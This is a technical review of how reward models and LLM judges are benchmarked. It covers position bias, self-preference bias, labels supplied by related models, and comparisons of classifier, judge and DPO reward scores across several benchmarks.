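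Some judges change their verdict more often than random guessing would when the two answers swap places. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of pairs in WP-Bench, one of the datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared with 50% for independent guesses. It could therefore be right in both orders on at most 21.3% of pairs. Its average accuracy over the two orders could still be as high as 60.7%, because a reversed verdict is right in one of the two orders.

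### Stronger models and reasoning

Answer order tends to affect larger models and models trained to reason less. In *Reliability without Validity*, these models favour one position less than small, cheap models do. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds almost no position bias when models think at length before answering, but it tests them on multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, so its results are only indirect evidence about judging.

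*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) had vision-language models compare images and found gaps of 30.2 to 34.6 points between the two orders. The gaps varied little with model size. Written reasoning doesn't always reduce the effect of order. In the pairwise tests of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that skipped written reasoning had fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders.

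In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the original when the two designs were shown in one order but not the other. For these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 was given a description of the flaw and checked whether the judge's explanation for its correct choice had identified it. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92.0% of its cases, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%.

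This weakens the case for giving a judge no credit when its verdict flips with answer order. Tan and colleagues treat contradictory verdicts as a sign that a judge is guessing or can't reliably tell the answers apart. The judges in *Tampered ML* were unreliable, but most of their correct verdicts had a good reason behind them. The result also limits the model that gives the first answer a constant bonus, because order seems to affect whether a judge notices the flaw at all. However, a language model from the same family as the judges named here did the checking.

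### Order among more than two answers

Position bias lowers a judge's score more when a prompt lists four answers than when it lists two. Suppose a judge is right in every order on 60% of items, wrong in every order on 10%, and picks the first answer on the remaining 30%. If the order is random, the right answer comes first a quarter of the time with four answers and half the time with two, so the judge's expected score is 67.5% with four answers and 75% with two.

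The stricter rule would be even harsher with four answers. Moving the right answer through all four positions takes four runs, and a judge that guessed independently each time would be right in all four for one item in 256 on average. Giving a quarter of a point for each correct run instead keeps the expected score from guessing at 25%, the same as for a classifier.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared ways to have a judge rank a list of answers. Asking directly for a ranking of the whole list produced the most position bias, and having the judge compare the answers in pairs first produced the least. Each pair could also be judged in a separate prompt, but four answers form six pairs, so covering both orders would take 12 runs instead of one.

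### What the remedies cost

Randomising the order of the answers needs no extra computation. It stops a benchmark from systematically favouring judges that lean towards one position, but each verdict can still depend on order. Running each pair in both orders shows which verdicts depend on order, but it doubles the computation, so comparing every pair among ten answers takes 90 runs instead of 45. The developer also has to decide how to handle pairs where the two verdicts contradict each other.

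Averaging the results from both orders can resolve some flipping pairs if the judge provides probabilities or ratings. In the earlier example, the log-odds for A were 1.5 with A first and −0.5 with A second. Averaging them cancels the position bonus and leaves 0.5, the value of d, so A wins. For the judge with 30 flipping pairs, averaging could give an accuracy from 60% to 90%, depending on how often its more confident verdict was correct. If order changes what the judge detects, as in *Tampered ML*, the bias may not cancel.

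*Will the Judge Flip?* tested a way to avoid some of the second runs. It trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from one run whether swapping the answers would flip the verdict. The probes worked on new pairs for all four judges tested. With a perfect probe, a developer could check the 100 pairs in the example with 130 runs instead of 200. The method needs access to the judge's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give, and predicting a flip doesn't show which answer is better.

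Training a judge to correct for answer order puts the extra work before the judge is used. Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1,000 pairs of writing in both orders, and it gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept the 500 pairs it judged correctly in both orders and used its explanations to train a judge from Qwen3-32B-Base. The new judge leaned towards the second answer at first, but reinforcement learning on data with balanced order moved its share of verdicts for the first answer towards 50%.

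The share of verdicts for the first answer still varied between training batches, so Jia and colleagues added a weight, which reduced the variation. If a batch of 100 verdicts contains 60 for the first answer and 40 for the second, a correct verdict for the first counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much in training, and a correct verdict for the second counts 60/50 = 1.2 times as much. However, a judge with a 50% share has no overall lean but could still change its verdict on many individual pairs when the answers are swapped.

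Qin and colleagues provide better evidence that training can reduce flips. They trained ReflectRM to choose between answers and also between two written analyses of the same pair, one of which had led to the correct verdict. At test time, it writes eight analyses, compares the one it is most confident in with each of the other seven, and takes a vote among the winners, for a total of 15 runs per pair. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B judged 54.3% of pairs correctly in both orders. Training alone raised this to 61.7% and the full procedure raised it to 64.5%, so most of the gain needs no extra runs at test time.

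The benefit was smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The same estimate of flips fell from 42% to 39% on PPE-Preference and rose from 26% to 28% on RMB.

Clearer criteria can reduce the effect of answer order without further training. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, criteria that the models wrote without examples narrowed the gap between the two orders to 27.8–31.6 points, while criteria developed with human guidance narrowed it to 8.9–10.3 points. The smaller gap is still large enough to change a ranking, and the experiment covered only images.

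A judge that picks the same answer in both orders can still be wrong. If it always prefers the longer answer, for example, swapping the answers won't reveal that bias.

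## When a reward model scores answers from its own family

Swapping two answers can't reveal whether a judge favours text it wrote itself, because each answer keeps its author in either position. Language models wrote most of the answers in these benchmarks, and some of those models or their close relatives also appear in the rankings as reward models. Shared origin can affect a ranking in three ways:

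- A judge may have written some of the test answers. GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in RewardBench and is also on its leaderboard.
- A classifier or DPO model may share a base model with the author of an answer, as when a classifier built from Llama 3.1 scores answers by a Llama 3.1 chat model.
- A related model may have supplied the labels that say which answer is right.

A reward model can score answers higher than their quality warrants if it wrote them or shares a base model with the model that did. This is called self-preference. Labels from a related model can also raise a reward model's benchmark score, even without self-preference, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

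### Separating favour from quality

A judge that often picks its own answers may simply have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. A panel of three unrelated judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen picked them 52.3% of the time, so it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would have suggested mild self-preference instead.

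Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the panel's win rate from the judge's own. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, then the measured self-preference is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The same bias has a larger effect when the two answers are close in quality. With b at 0.5, the judge's chance of picking its own answer rises by 12 percentage points if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but by only 2 if its own is much better (δ = 3). Two equally biased judges can therefore get different results if one judge's answers are closer in quality to the competing answers.

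The result also depends on the panel. In a check on 100 prompts, the panel agreed with human labellers on 74% of the pairs, and one model's win rate was 3 points higher with the panel's judgments than with the labellers'. A measured self-preference of 2 or 3 points is therefore hard to tell from zero.

A bigger problem is that a weak judge can appear to favour its own answers when it is only guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a measured self-preference of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a judge that guessed at random would pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win only 5% of the time, its measured self-preference would be 45 points.

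### A control for poor judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this problem in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They start with questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than its rival's and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for the replacement. They count as self-preference only the amount by which the judge is more likely to vote for its own answer than for the replacement.

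Across 37,448 comparisons using the methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, the control accounted on average for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which are above 100% because the judge favoured the other model's inferior answer over its own. Averaging the 50 results outside summarisation reproduces the published figure. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so most of the apparent bias still disappears.

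The effect of model size also reverses. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 judges chose their own inferior answer on AlpacaEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and how much of that remains after the control.

| Judge size | AlpacaEval: votes for own inferior answer | Excess over control | MMLU: votes for own inferior answer | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
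| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| 72B | Not tested | Not tested | 62.0% | 19.3 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing and treated its own inferior answers like any other inferior answers. The larger judges made fewer mistakes on AlpacaEval, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers. This doesn't necessarily make them worse judges overall, because a strong model writes the worse answer less often. If the 72B model's answer were worse in 10% of pairs, an excess of 19.3 points would lower its accuracy by 1.9 points.

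The control can also remove some of a judge's preference for its own family. Roytburg and colleagues accept any other model's inferior answer as the replacement, and they don't describe excluding models from the judge's family. If a 72B Qwen judge favours all Qwen answers, replacing its own answer with one by a 32B Qwen model would hide part of that preference. The replacement may also be better or worse than the original answer, since they only know that both lost to the same rival. They report similar results after restricting replacements to answers with the same mistake, or to models of similar ability.

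### Twenty judges and equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average ratings differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

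The researchers recorded how often a judge picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which is how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had a difference close to zero. The last column of the table is an estimate from the baseline.

| Judge | Picked own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference in points | Same verdict in both orders on other models' answers |
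|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 | 68% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 3.5 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Each third-party pair can be counted in the baseline twice, with a different answer designated each time. When a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, exactly one of the two entries counts as a pick. The baseline is therefore about half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, and it corrects for position bias.

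The baseline can't fully remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say that it removes these too. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answer 100% of the time, which is 50 points above the baseline of 50%. By the definition above, this is still self-preference if length adds nothing to quality, and it would affect a ranking in the same way, but the judge doesn't need to recognise its own text to behave like this.

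Several of the negative results are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 almost never picked its own answer in both orders, but it gave consistent verdicts on only about a fifth of other models' pairs. Three more of the nine judges with negative results were at least as inconsistent. These four may have disfavoured their own answers, or they may just have been less consistent when their own answer was in the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case because it was usually consistent on other models' answers and still picked its own only 19% of the time.

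The equal ratings are also approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini's ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 allowed within a pair. When human experts checked deliberately difficult pairs, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of them about whether the answers were equally good.

### Judging by checklist

A judge can favour its own answers even when it scores them against a checklist. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines judges that give a yes or no for each of several criteria. In one experiment, the criteria were unit tests for programming problems from LiveCodeBench. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's.

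Part of this may be because a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when judging, and so accept the same error from any author. Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by difficulty to see whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge, and the ratio was still 13.7 among the hardest. However, this doesn't rule out a misreading specific to GPT-5. A stricter test would have GPT-5 judge another model's code containing the same mistake.

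They also used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. The reference was a majority vote of five judges from different families. For each judge, they measured how far its score for a model exceeded the reference, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 by 4.6.

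These are the two largest of 12 results. The other ten range from −2.1 to 2.6 points, and the median of all 12 is about half a point. Not all of Gemma's 10.9 points are specific to Gemma as a judge, because Qwen 3 4B, an unrelated judge of the same size, overrated Gemma's answers by 4.1 points. Still, Gemma 3 4B also overrated answers from larger Gemma models by 5.8 and 8.5 points, which is consistent with a preference for its whole family.

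Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference in pairwise judging than with checklists or direct ratings. A panel of judges reduced it without eliminating it.

The same judge can favour itself on one task and disfavour itself on another. Gemma 3 12B and 27B favoured themselves by 18 and 15 points in the pairwise comparisons by Yang and colleagues, but both slightly underrated themselves on HealthBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured itself in the pairwise comparisons and slightly overrated itself on HealthBench. A leaderboard therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed number of points for each judge.

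### Classifiers and their base models

A classifier reward model starts as a language model that can write answers. Malik and colleagues tested whether classifiers favour the answers of that starting model. They collected eight models' answers to 977 chat prompts and scored them with classifiers built from Tülu, Llama and Qwen models. They then compared the eight models by their answers' average rank across the prompts rather than by raw score.

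They then compared how different classifiers ranked the same answers. If classifiers built from Qwen ranked Qwen's answers third on average and the others ranked them fourth, answer quality couldn't explain the difference, because every classifier scored the same text. The classifiers favoured answers from their own base model or its family by a small but statistically significant amount.

The training data had a separate effect. Classifiers trained on the Tülu preference data ranked Tülu answers higher than classifiers trained on the Skywork collection did. The Tülu data includes answers by a Tülu model, and Ai2 had also used this data to train Tülu with DPO. The classifiers still leaned towards their base model when Malik and colleagues separated them by training data.

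The classifiers differ, but the comparison doesn't show which is right. Qwen-based classifiers might overrate Qwen's answers, or they might recognise strengths that other classifiers miss. Malik and colleagues also don't report how many points of accuracy the lean adds or removes, so its effect on a leaderboard is unknown.

Shared training data may reduce differences between judges too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen base model on the same conversations and measured self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the Instruct versions, which Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data. Self-preference also fell when another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, which suggests that familiar style accounts for part of it.

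### What the reference model removes

RewardBench scores one implicit reward model, Tülu 2 DPO 70B, on some of its own answers. The benchmark's AlpacaEval Hard subset has 95 pairs in which that model wrote the chosen answer and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rejected one.

A language model usually gives its own answers a high probability, and dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of this advantage. Suppose Tülu's answer has a log-probability of −120 under the trained model and −128 under the reference model, while the other answer has −200 and −203. The reference-free score puts Tülu's answer 80 ahead. Subtracting the reference log-probabilities cuts the lead to 5. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, a lead of 0.5.

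The part that remains comes from DPO training. Over answers sampled from the trained model π, the average implicit reward is

β × E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is positive whenever training has changed the model's probabilities. For answers sampled from another model q, the average is

β × [ KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π) ]

The average implicit reward for answers sampled from a model q is positive only if the trained model gives those answers a higher average log-probability than the reference model does. For answers sampled from the reference model itself, the average is zero or negative. So the implicit reward scores the trained model's own answers higher on average than the reference model's, whether or not DPO improved them.

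Dividing by the reference probability removes biases that the two models share, such as one towards common phrases. It leaves whatever DPO changed, which could be better reasoning or just a preference for longer lists. Higher scores for the family's own answers would be self-preference only to the extent that they exceed the gain in quality. The five studies tested classifiers or judges, and no one appears to have measured the size of the effect for implicit rewards. Researchers could do so by having DPO models from several families rank the same answers, as Malik and colleagues did with classifiers.

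Self-preference can have only a limited effect on RewardBench scores. AlpacaEval Hard makes up 95 of the 358 items in Chat, and Chat counts for two ninths of the final score. If self-preference raised Tülu's accuracy on that subset by 10 points, its Chat score would rise by 2.7 points and its final score by 0.6, less than half of the 1.3 points by which it trails StableLM 2 12B Chat.

### Labels from a related model

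Language models determined the correct answers in the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2. GPT-4o first labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also on the leaderboard. It would score 100% on the remaining items if it always repeated its verdicts from the filtering, but it scores 73.3%, lower than 16 of the 20 other models in the published table of top results. Its verdicts may have changed because the leaderboard's prompts ask for the best answer or a rating, while the filtering prompt asked for the most accurate answer. The filter probably still helped Claude, since it removed items that Claude had got wrong, but the published results don't show by how much.

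GPT-4o's labels may have helped some classifiers indirectly. The Tülu preference data consists of about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged. Malik and colleagues trained classifiers from five 7B or 8B models on either the Tülu data or the smaller Skywork collection. The Tülu-trained classifiers beat the Skywork-trained ones by 8.5 to 12.9 points on Factuality, where GPT-4o supplied the first labels. On Precise Instruction Following, where a program checks the answers, they score higher in only one of the five comparisons.

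This pattern could arise if the classifiers learned GPT-4o's judgments and then did well on a test that GPT-4o helped label. But the Tülu data might instead teach more about factual accuracy, and Malik and colleagues don't test either explanation. Having people label a sample of the Factuality items would help separate the two explanations, because a lead that came from shared errors should shrink under human labels.

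A reward model can also be related through training data to the model that wrote an answer. Pombal and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) showing that a judge can favour models trained on text it generated. Model names alone may not reveal this connection.

### From bias to accuracy

Self-preference can raise or lower a reward model's accuracy, depending on whether its own answers are the right ones. Suppose a judge wrote the chosen answer in 30% of the pairs and the rejected answer in 10%, and other models wrote everything else. If bias turns 5% of the verdicts on these pairs towards the judge's own answer, then

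change in accuracy = 0.05 × 30% − 0.05 × 10% = 1.0 point

The judge gains 1.5 points where its answer is right and loses 0.5 where it is wrong.

The bias can raise the judge's accuracy only by correcting its mistakes. If the judge were already right on 98% of the pairs where it wrote the chosen answer, the bias could correct at most the remaining 2%. Correcting all of them would add 0.6 points, but the judge would also lose 0.5, for a net gain of only 0.1.

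In RewardBench, GPT-4 models wrote the chosen answers in some pairs and the rejected answers in others. In AlpacaEval Easy, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the 100 chosen answers, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. In GPTOut, a 47-item subset of Chat Hard, GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers after researchers prompted it for plausible but unhelpful text.

If bias turned 5% of a GPT-4 judge's verdicts towards GPT-4's answers in both subsets, its Chat score would rise by 1.4 points, its Chat Hard score would fall by 0.5 and its final score would rise by 0.2. But Alpaca 7B's answers are so weak that a good judge should make few mistakes in the easy subset, so the bias would have few to correct. The loss on the deliberately misleading answers could then outweigh the gain.

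Balancing authorship removes the average effect if the bias changes verdicts equally often in both directions. If the judge's answers are chosen in 20% of pairs and rejected in another 20%, the same 5% bias adds 1 point of accuracy on the first group and subtracts 1 point on the second. Overall accuracy stays the same, but 2% of all verdicts have changed, and half of those are now wrong. On a different set of pairs, the same bias could raise or lower the judge's accuracy.

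This balance still holds in RewardBench 2's four-answer format, even though three of the four answers are wrong. Adding the same small bonus to all four scores changes nothing, so the gain from giving it to the right answer must equal the total loss from giving it to each wrong answer in turn. The average effect is zero if a family is equally likely to have written any of the four. A strong model probably writes the right answer more often than that, so reward models from its family could still benefit.

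Malik and colleagues used answers from many models because they had found that classifiers favour answers from their own family. In Precise Instruction Following, the same model writes all four answers to a prompt, so favouring that model can't help or hurt a reward model's score. The other domains represent model families unevenly. Four of the nine models that wrote answers for Factuality are built on Llama 3.1, as are four of the eight for Focus. No Google model is listed as a source of answers in any domain. A Gemini judge or a Gemma-based classifier therefore has little chance to gain or lose from self-preference, while a Llama-based classifier often scores answers from its own family.

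For Factuality, Malik and colleagues tested reward models on items that mixed answers from several models and on items whose four answers all came from one model. Scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so changing which models wrote the answers didn't drastically reorder the reward models, though some could still have changed places.

If a benchmark publishes which model wrote each answer, its users can check whether a judge favours its own family. Suppose a judge gets 90% of pairs right when its family wrote the chosen answer and 70% when its family wrote the rejected one, while unrelated judges of similar accuracy get 86% and 74% on the same pairs. The unrelated judges' gap suggests that the difference in difficulty between the two sets of pairs accounts for about 12 points. The other 8 points of the first judge's 20-point gap suggest that it favours its own family.

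## What shared benchmarks have reported

On RewardBench in 2024, the classifier ArmoRM led with 89.0, followed by the generative judge Gemini 1.5 Pro with 88.1. The best DPO model scored 77.4. If this order came from differences between the three methods, it should also appear on other benchmarks.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers and judges. GPT-4o led with 73.8%. The best classifier was Starling-RM-34B with 71.2%, although it had trailed ArmoRM by 7.6 points on RewardBench. ArmoRM came 11th on *RMB* with 64.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came 16th with 56.5%.

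### Where the right answers come from

JudgeBench uses questions with checkable answers. Tan and colleagues took them from exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and coding contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. Automatic checks marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers dropped answers on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with those checks. For each question that had both a right and a wrong answer, they paired one of each. This gave 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

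Having one model write every answer keeps the style of each pair similar, but it makes the benchmark harder for that model. If GPT-4o sometimes gets a question wrong, it probably also has trouble recognising the right answer. Tan and colleagues tested this with 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching from GPT-4o's pairs to Claude's lowered Claude's accuracy from 64.3% to 44.8% but GPT-4o's only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so Claude went from being the more accurate judge to the less accurate one.

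RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from people using chatbots. Malik and colleagues chose new prompts because many older benchmarks reuse questions that developers may have trained on. Labelling methods vary by domain. Instruction checks supplied some labels, and two language models labelled Factuality. In Maths, a majority vote picked out candidate answers, and the researchers then verified every item by hand. In Safety, GPT-4o applied written criteria and people checked each example.

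RMB relies much more on one language model, GPT-4 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues collected answers from 14 models to real users' requests, covering 37 situations that call for a helpful answer and 12 that test harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer to each request should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale. The benchmark pairs answers with different ratings, which gives more than 18,000 pairs. It also has lists with one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model has to rank the winner above every loser.

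When people judged a sample of RMB's pairs, they agreed with the labels from GPT-4 Turbo on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model could therefore lose points for agreeing with people where GPT-4 Turbo does not. GPT-4o, which scored highest, comes from the same developer as GPT-4 Turbo and may share some of its errors. Its lead over Starling is only 2.6 points, so shared errors could account for it.

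In *Personalized RewardBench*, the right answer depends on who asked. Ma and colleagues used 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote the chosen answer to meet those wishes and the rejected answer to avoid them. Human raters gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5.

Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user in the main results, because adding a user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. They explain the models' above-chance scores by an overlap between what one user wants and what people want in general. The raters' scores support this explanation, since the raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones). Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer at least 97.8% of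 the time when given the list of wishes, so the labels are clear to a model that has this information.

*RMGAP* has 1,097 items, each with four answers in different styles. In an item about armed robbery, a short, formal definition is the right answer for someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation is right for someone planning a workshop for teenagers. Each answer is right for three differently worded prompts, so each item has 12 prompts. Two language models reviewed the answers and prompts, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the items.

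Under this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the right answer 25% of the time. Judging general answer quality therefore doesn't raise a model's score above chance unless the model also uses the prompt.

### The best score in each family

The table gives the best published score for each family, in percent. The figures for *Personalized RewardBench* are arithmetic averages over its three domains.

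| Benchmark | Date | Best classifier | Best judge | Best implicit reward | Differences in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2024 | 89.0 (ArmoRM) | 88.1 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 77.4 (StableLM 2 12B Chat) | Gemini has no score for Prior Sets |
| JudgeBench | 2024, later updated | 64.3 (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B) | 80.9 (o3-mini, high effort) | Not tested | Contradictory verdicts count as wrong, which affects only judges |
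| RMB | 2025 | 71.2 (Starling-RM-34B) | 73.8 (GPT-4o) | Not tested | Classifiers score answers separately; judges compare them |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | 82.1 (LMUnit, 72B) | None among the 21 top models | Judges get the better result from two prompts |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 2026 | 70.9 (InternLM2-7B-Reward) | 74.6 (Gemini 3 Flash) | Not tested | Judges see each pair once, in random order |
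| *RMGAP*, pairs | 2026 | 70.0 (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 69.8 (Qwen3-235B) | 55.4 (Tülu 3 8B DPO) | This judge ranks all four answers together; the others score each alone |
| *RMGAP*, best of four | 2026 | 49.2 (same model) | 49.3 (same model) | 31.1 (same model) | Same as above |

Scores are comparable only within a row, and even then subject to the qualifications in the last column. JudgeBench's items are different from RewardBench's and much harder, so the score of 64.3 on it doesn't mean that classifiers got worse after RewardBench.

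JudgeBench's rule puts judges at a disadvantage, so o3-mini's 16.6-point lead over the best classifier probably understates its advantage. On RewardBench 2, a classifier leads even though the choice of two prompts favours the judges. Classifiers and judges perform about the same on RMGAP.

The two rows for *RMGAP* also show how much the format matters. If each answer's score contained its own random error, a model that is right on 70% of pairs would pick the best of four about 47% of the time, so almost all of the drop from 70.0% to 49.2% comes from having three competing answers instead of one. *RMGAP* instead interprets the drop as a sign that reward models can't reliably find the best of several answers. For the DPO model, the same calculation turns 55.4% into about 30%.

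Newer judges may score higher than those in the table. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and the newest judge Ma and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is from February 2026.

### Do judges trail classifiers?

Lambert's textbook says that judges tend to trail existing reward models on these benchmarks. But Zhou and colleagues stress judges' potential, and *RRC* reports that judges rank answers significantly better than classifiers trained on the same data. In the table, judges lead on three benchmarks (JudgeBench, RMB and *Personalized RewardBench*), classifiers lead on two, and *RMGAP* has no clear winner.

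Model size explains part of the disagreement. The leading judges tend to be large general models, while many of the leading classifiers have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The developer Skywork has built a classifier and a trained judge from Llama 3.1 8B, so the two can be compared at the same size with each other and with the original model as a prompted judge.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | RMB, helpfulness pairs | JudgeBench |
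|---|---|---|
| Skywork's classifier | 78.1 | 62.3 |
| Skywork's trained judge | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Prompted judge | 67.5 | 40.9 |

At this size, the classifier scores higher on both benchmarks. JudgeBench's strict rule could account for some of its lead there, but RMB only counts whether the judge picked the chosen answer. Prompted judges improve a lot with size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gets 81.1% on the same RMB pairs, 3 points more than the small classifier. On JudgeBench, though, even the 405-billion-parameter version gets only 56.9%.

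Classifiers gain less reliably from size. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter classifier beats the 7-billion one by 4 points on JudgeBench, but trails it by 4 on RMB and by 5 on *Personalized RewardBench*. A developer with little computing power thus has a good reason to prefer a classifier, while one who can already run a large model may find it a good judge without further training.

Training data matters at least as much as the choice of family. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's first classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1. Its second, trained on a larger and newly curated collection of preference pairs, scored 84.1. That 11-point gain is more than five times the 2-point gap between the best classifier and the best judge, and a judge would lead the table if Skywork's second series were excluded.

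### Training both on the same data

*RRC* controls for size and base model by training a classifier and a judge from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the same preference dataset. The judge ranked answers significantly better than the classifier on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The paper argues that a language model is better suited to comparing answers than to giving each one a score.

However, the two models learned from slightly different information. The dataset includes people's written explanations for their choices, and the judge learned to reason from them, which a standard classifier can't do. The judge also saw both answers together and used extra computation to write out its reasoning, so the experiment changed at least three things at once.

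These extras may matter, because the pointwise judge that Razin and colleagues trained had none of them and showed no clear advantage over a classifier trained on the same pairs. Retraining the judge in the *RRC* experiment without the human explanations and comparing all three models could separate the causes.

### Judges do best on problems they can solve

The type of item explains much of the remaining disagreement. The next table compares the best classifier with the best judge on individual parts of three benchmarks. The classifier and judge may be different models in each row.

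| Benchmark | Items | Best classifier | Best judge | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Coding | 54.8 | 100.0 | 45.2 |
| JudgeBench | Reasoning | 69.4 | 89.8 | 20.4 |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | 63.0 | 67.5 | 4.5 |
| JudgeBench | Maths | 83.9 | 87.5 | 3.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 12.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | −4.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 96.9 | 91.3 | −5.6 |
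| *RMGAP* | Reasoning | 65.9 | 70.6 | 4.8 |
| *RMGAP* | Writing | 67.7 | 65.6 | −2.1 |

Judges have their largest leads on coding, logic and maths, where they can work out the solution before choosing. Under the JudgeBench prompt, the judge writes its own answer first and then compares the other two. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort, a setting classifiers don't have, increases its overall score from 70.6% at low effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

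Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o scored 54.6% and 56.6%. This suggests that a judge can recognise a right answer about as often as it can find one. The match is weaker within single subjects. All four models were better at solving than judging in coding, and the reverse was true in maths.

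The judge's lead on reasoning items in *RMGAP* can't come from being better at solving the problems, because *RMGAP* checked that the maths and code answers were correct, so they differ only in style. On JudgeBench's maths items, the best classifier comes within 4 points of o3-mini, which shows that a classifier can sometimes come close to a judge without reasoning at length.

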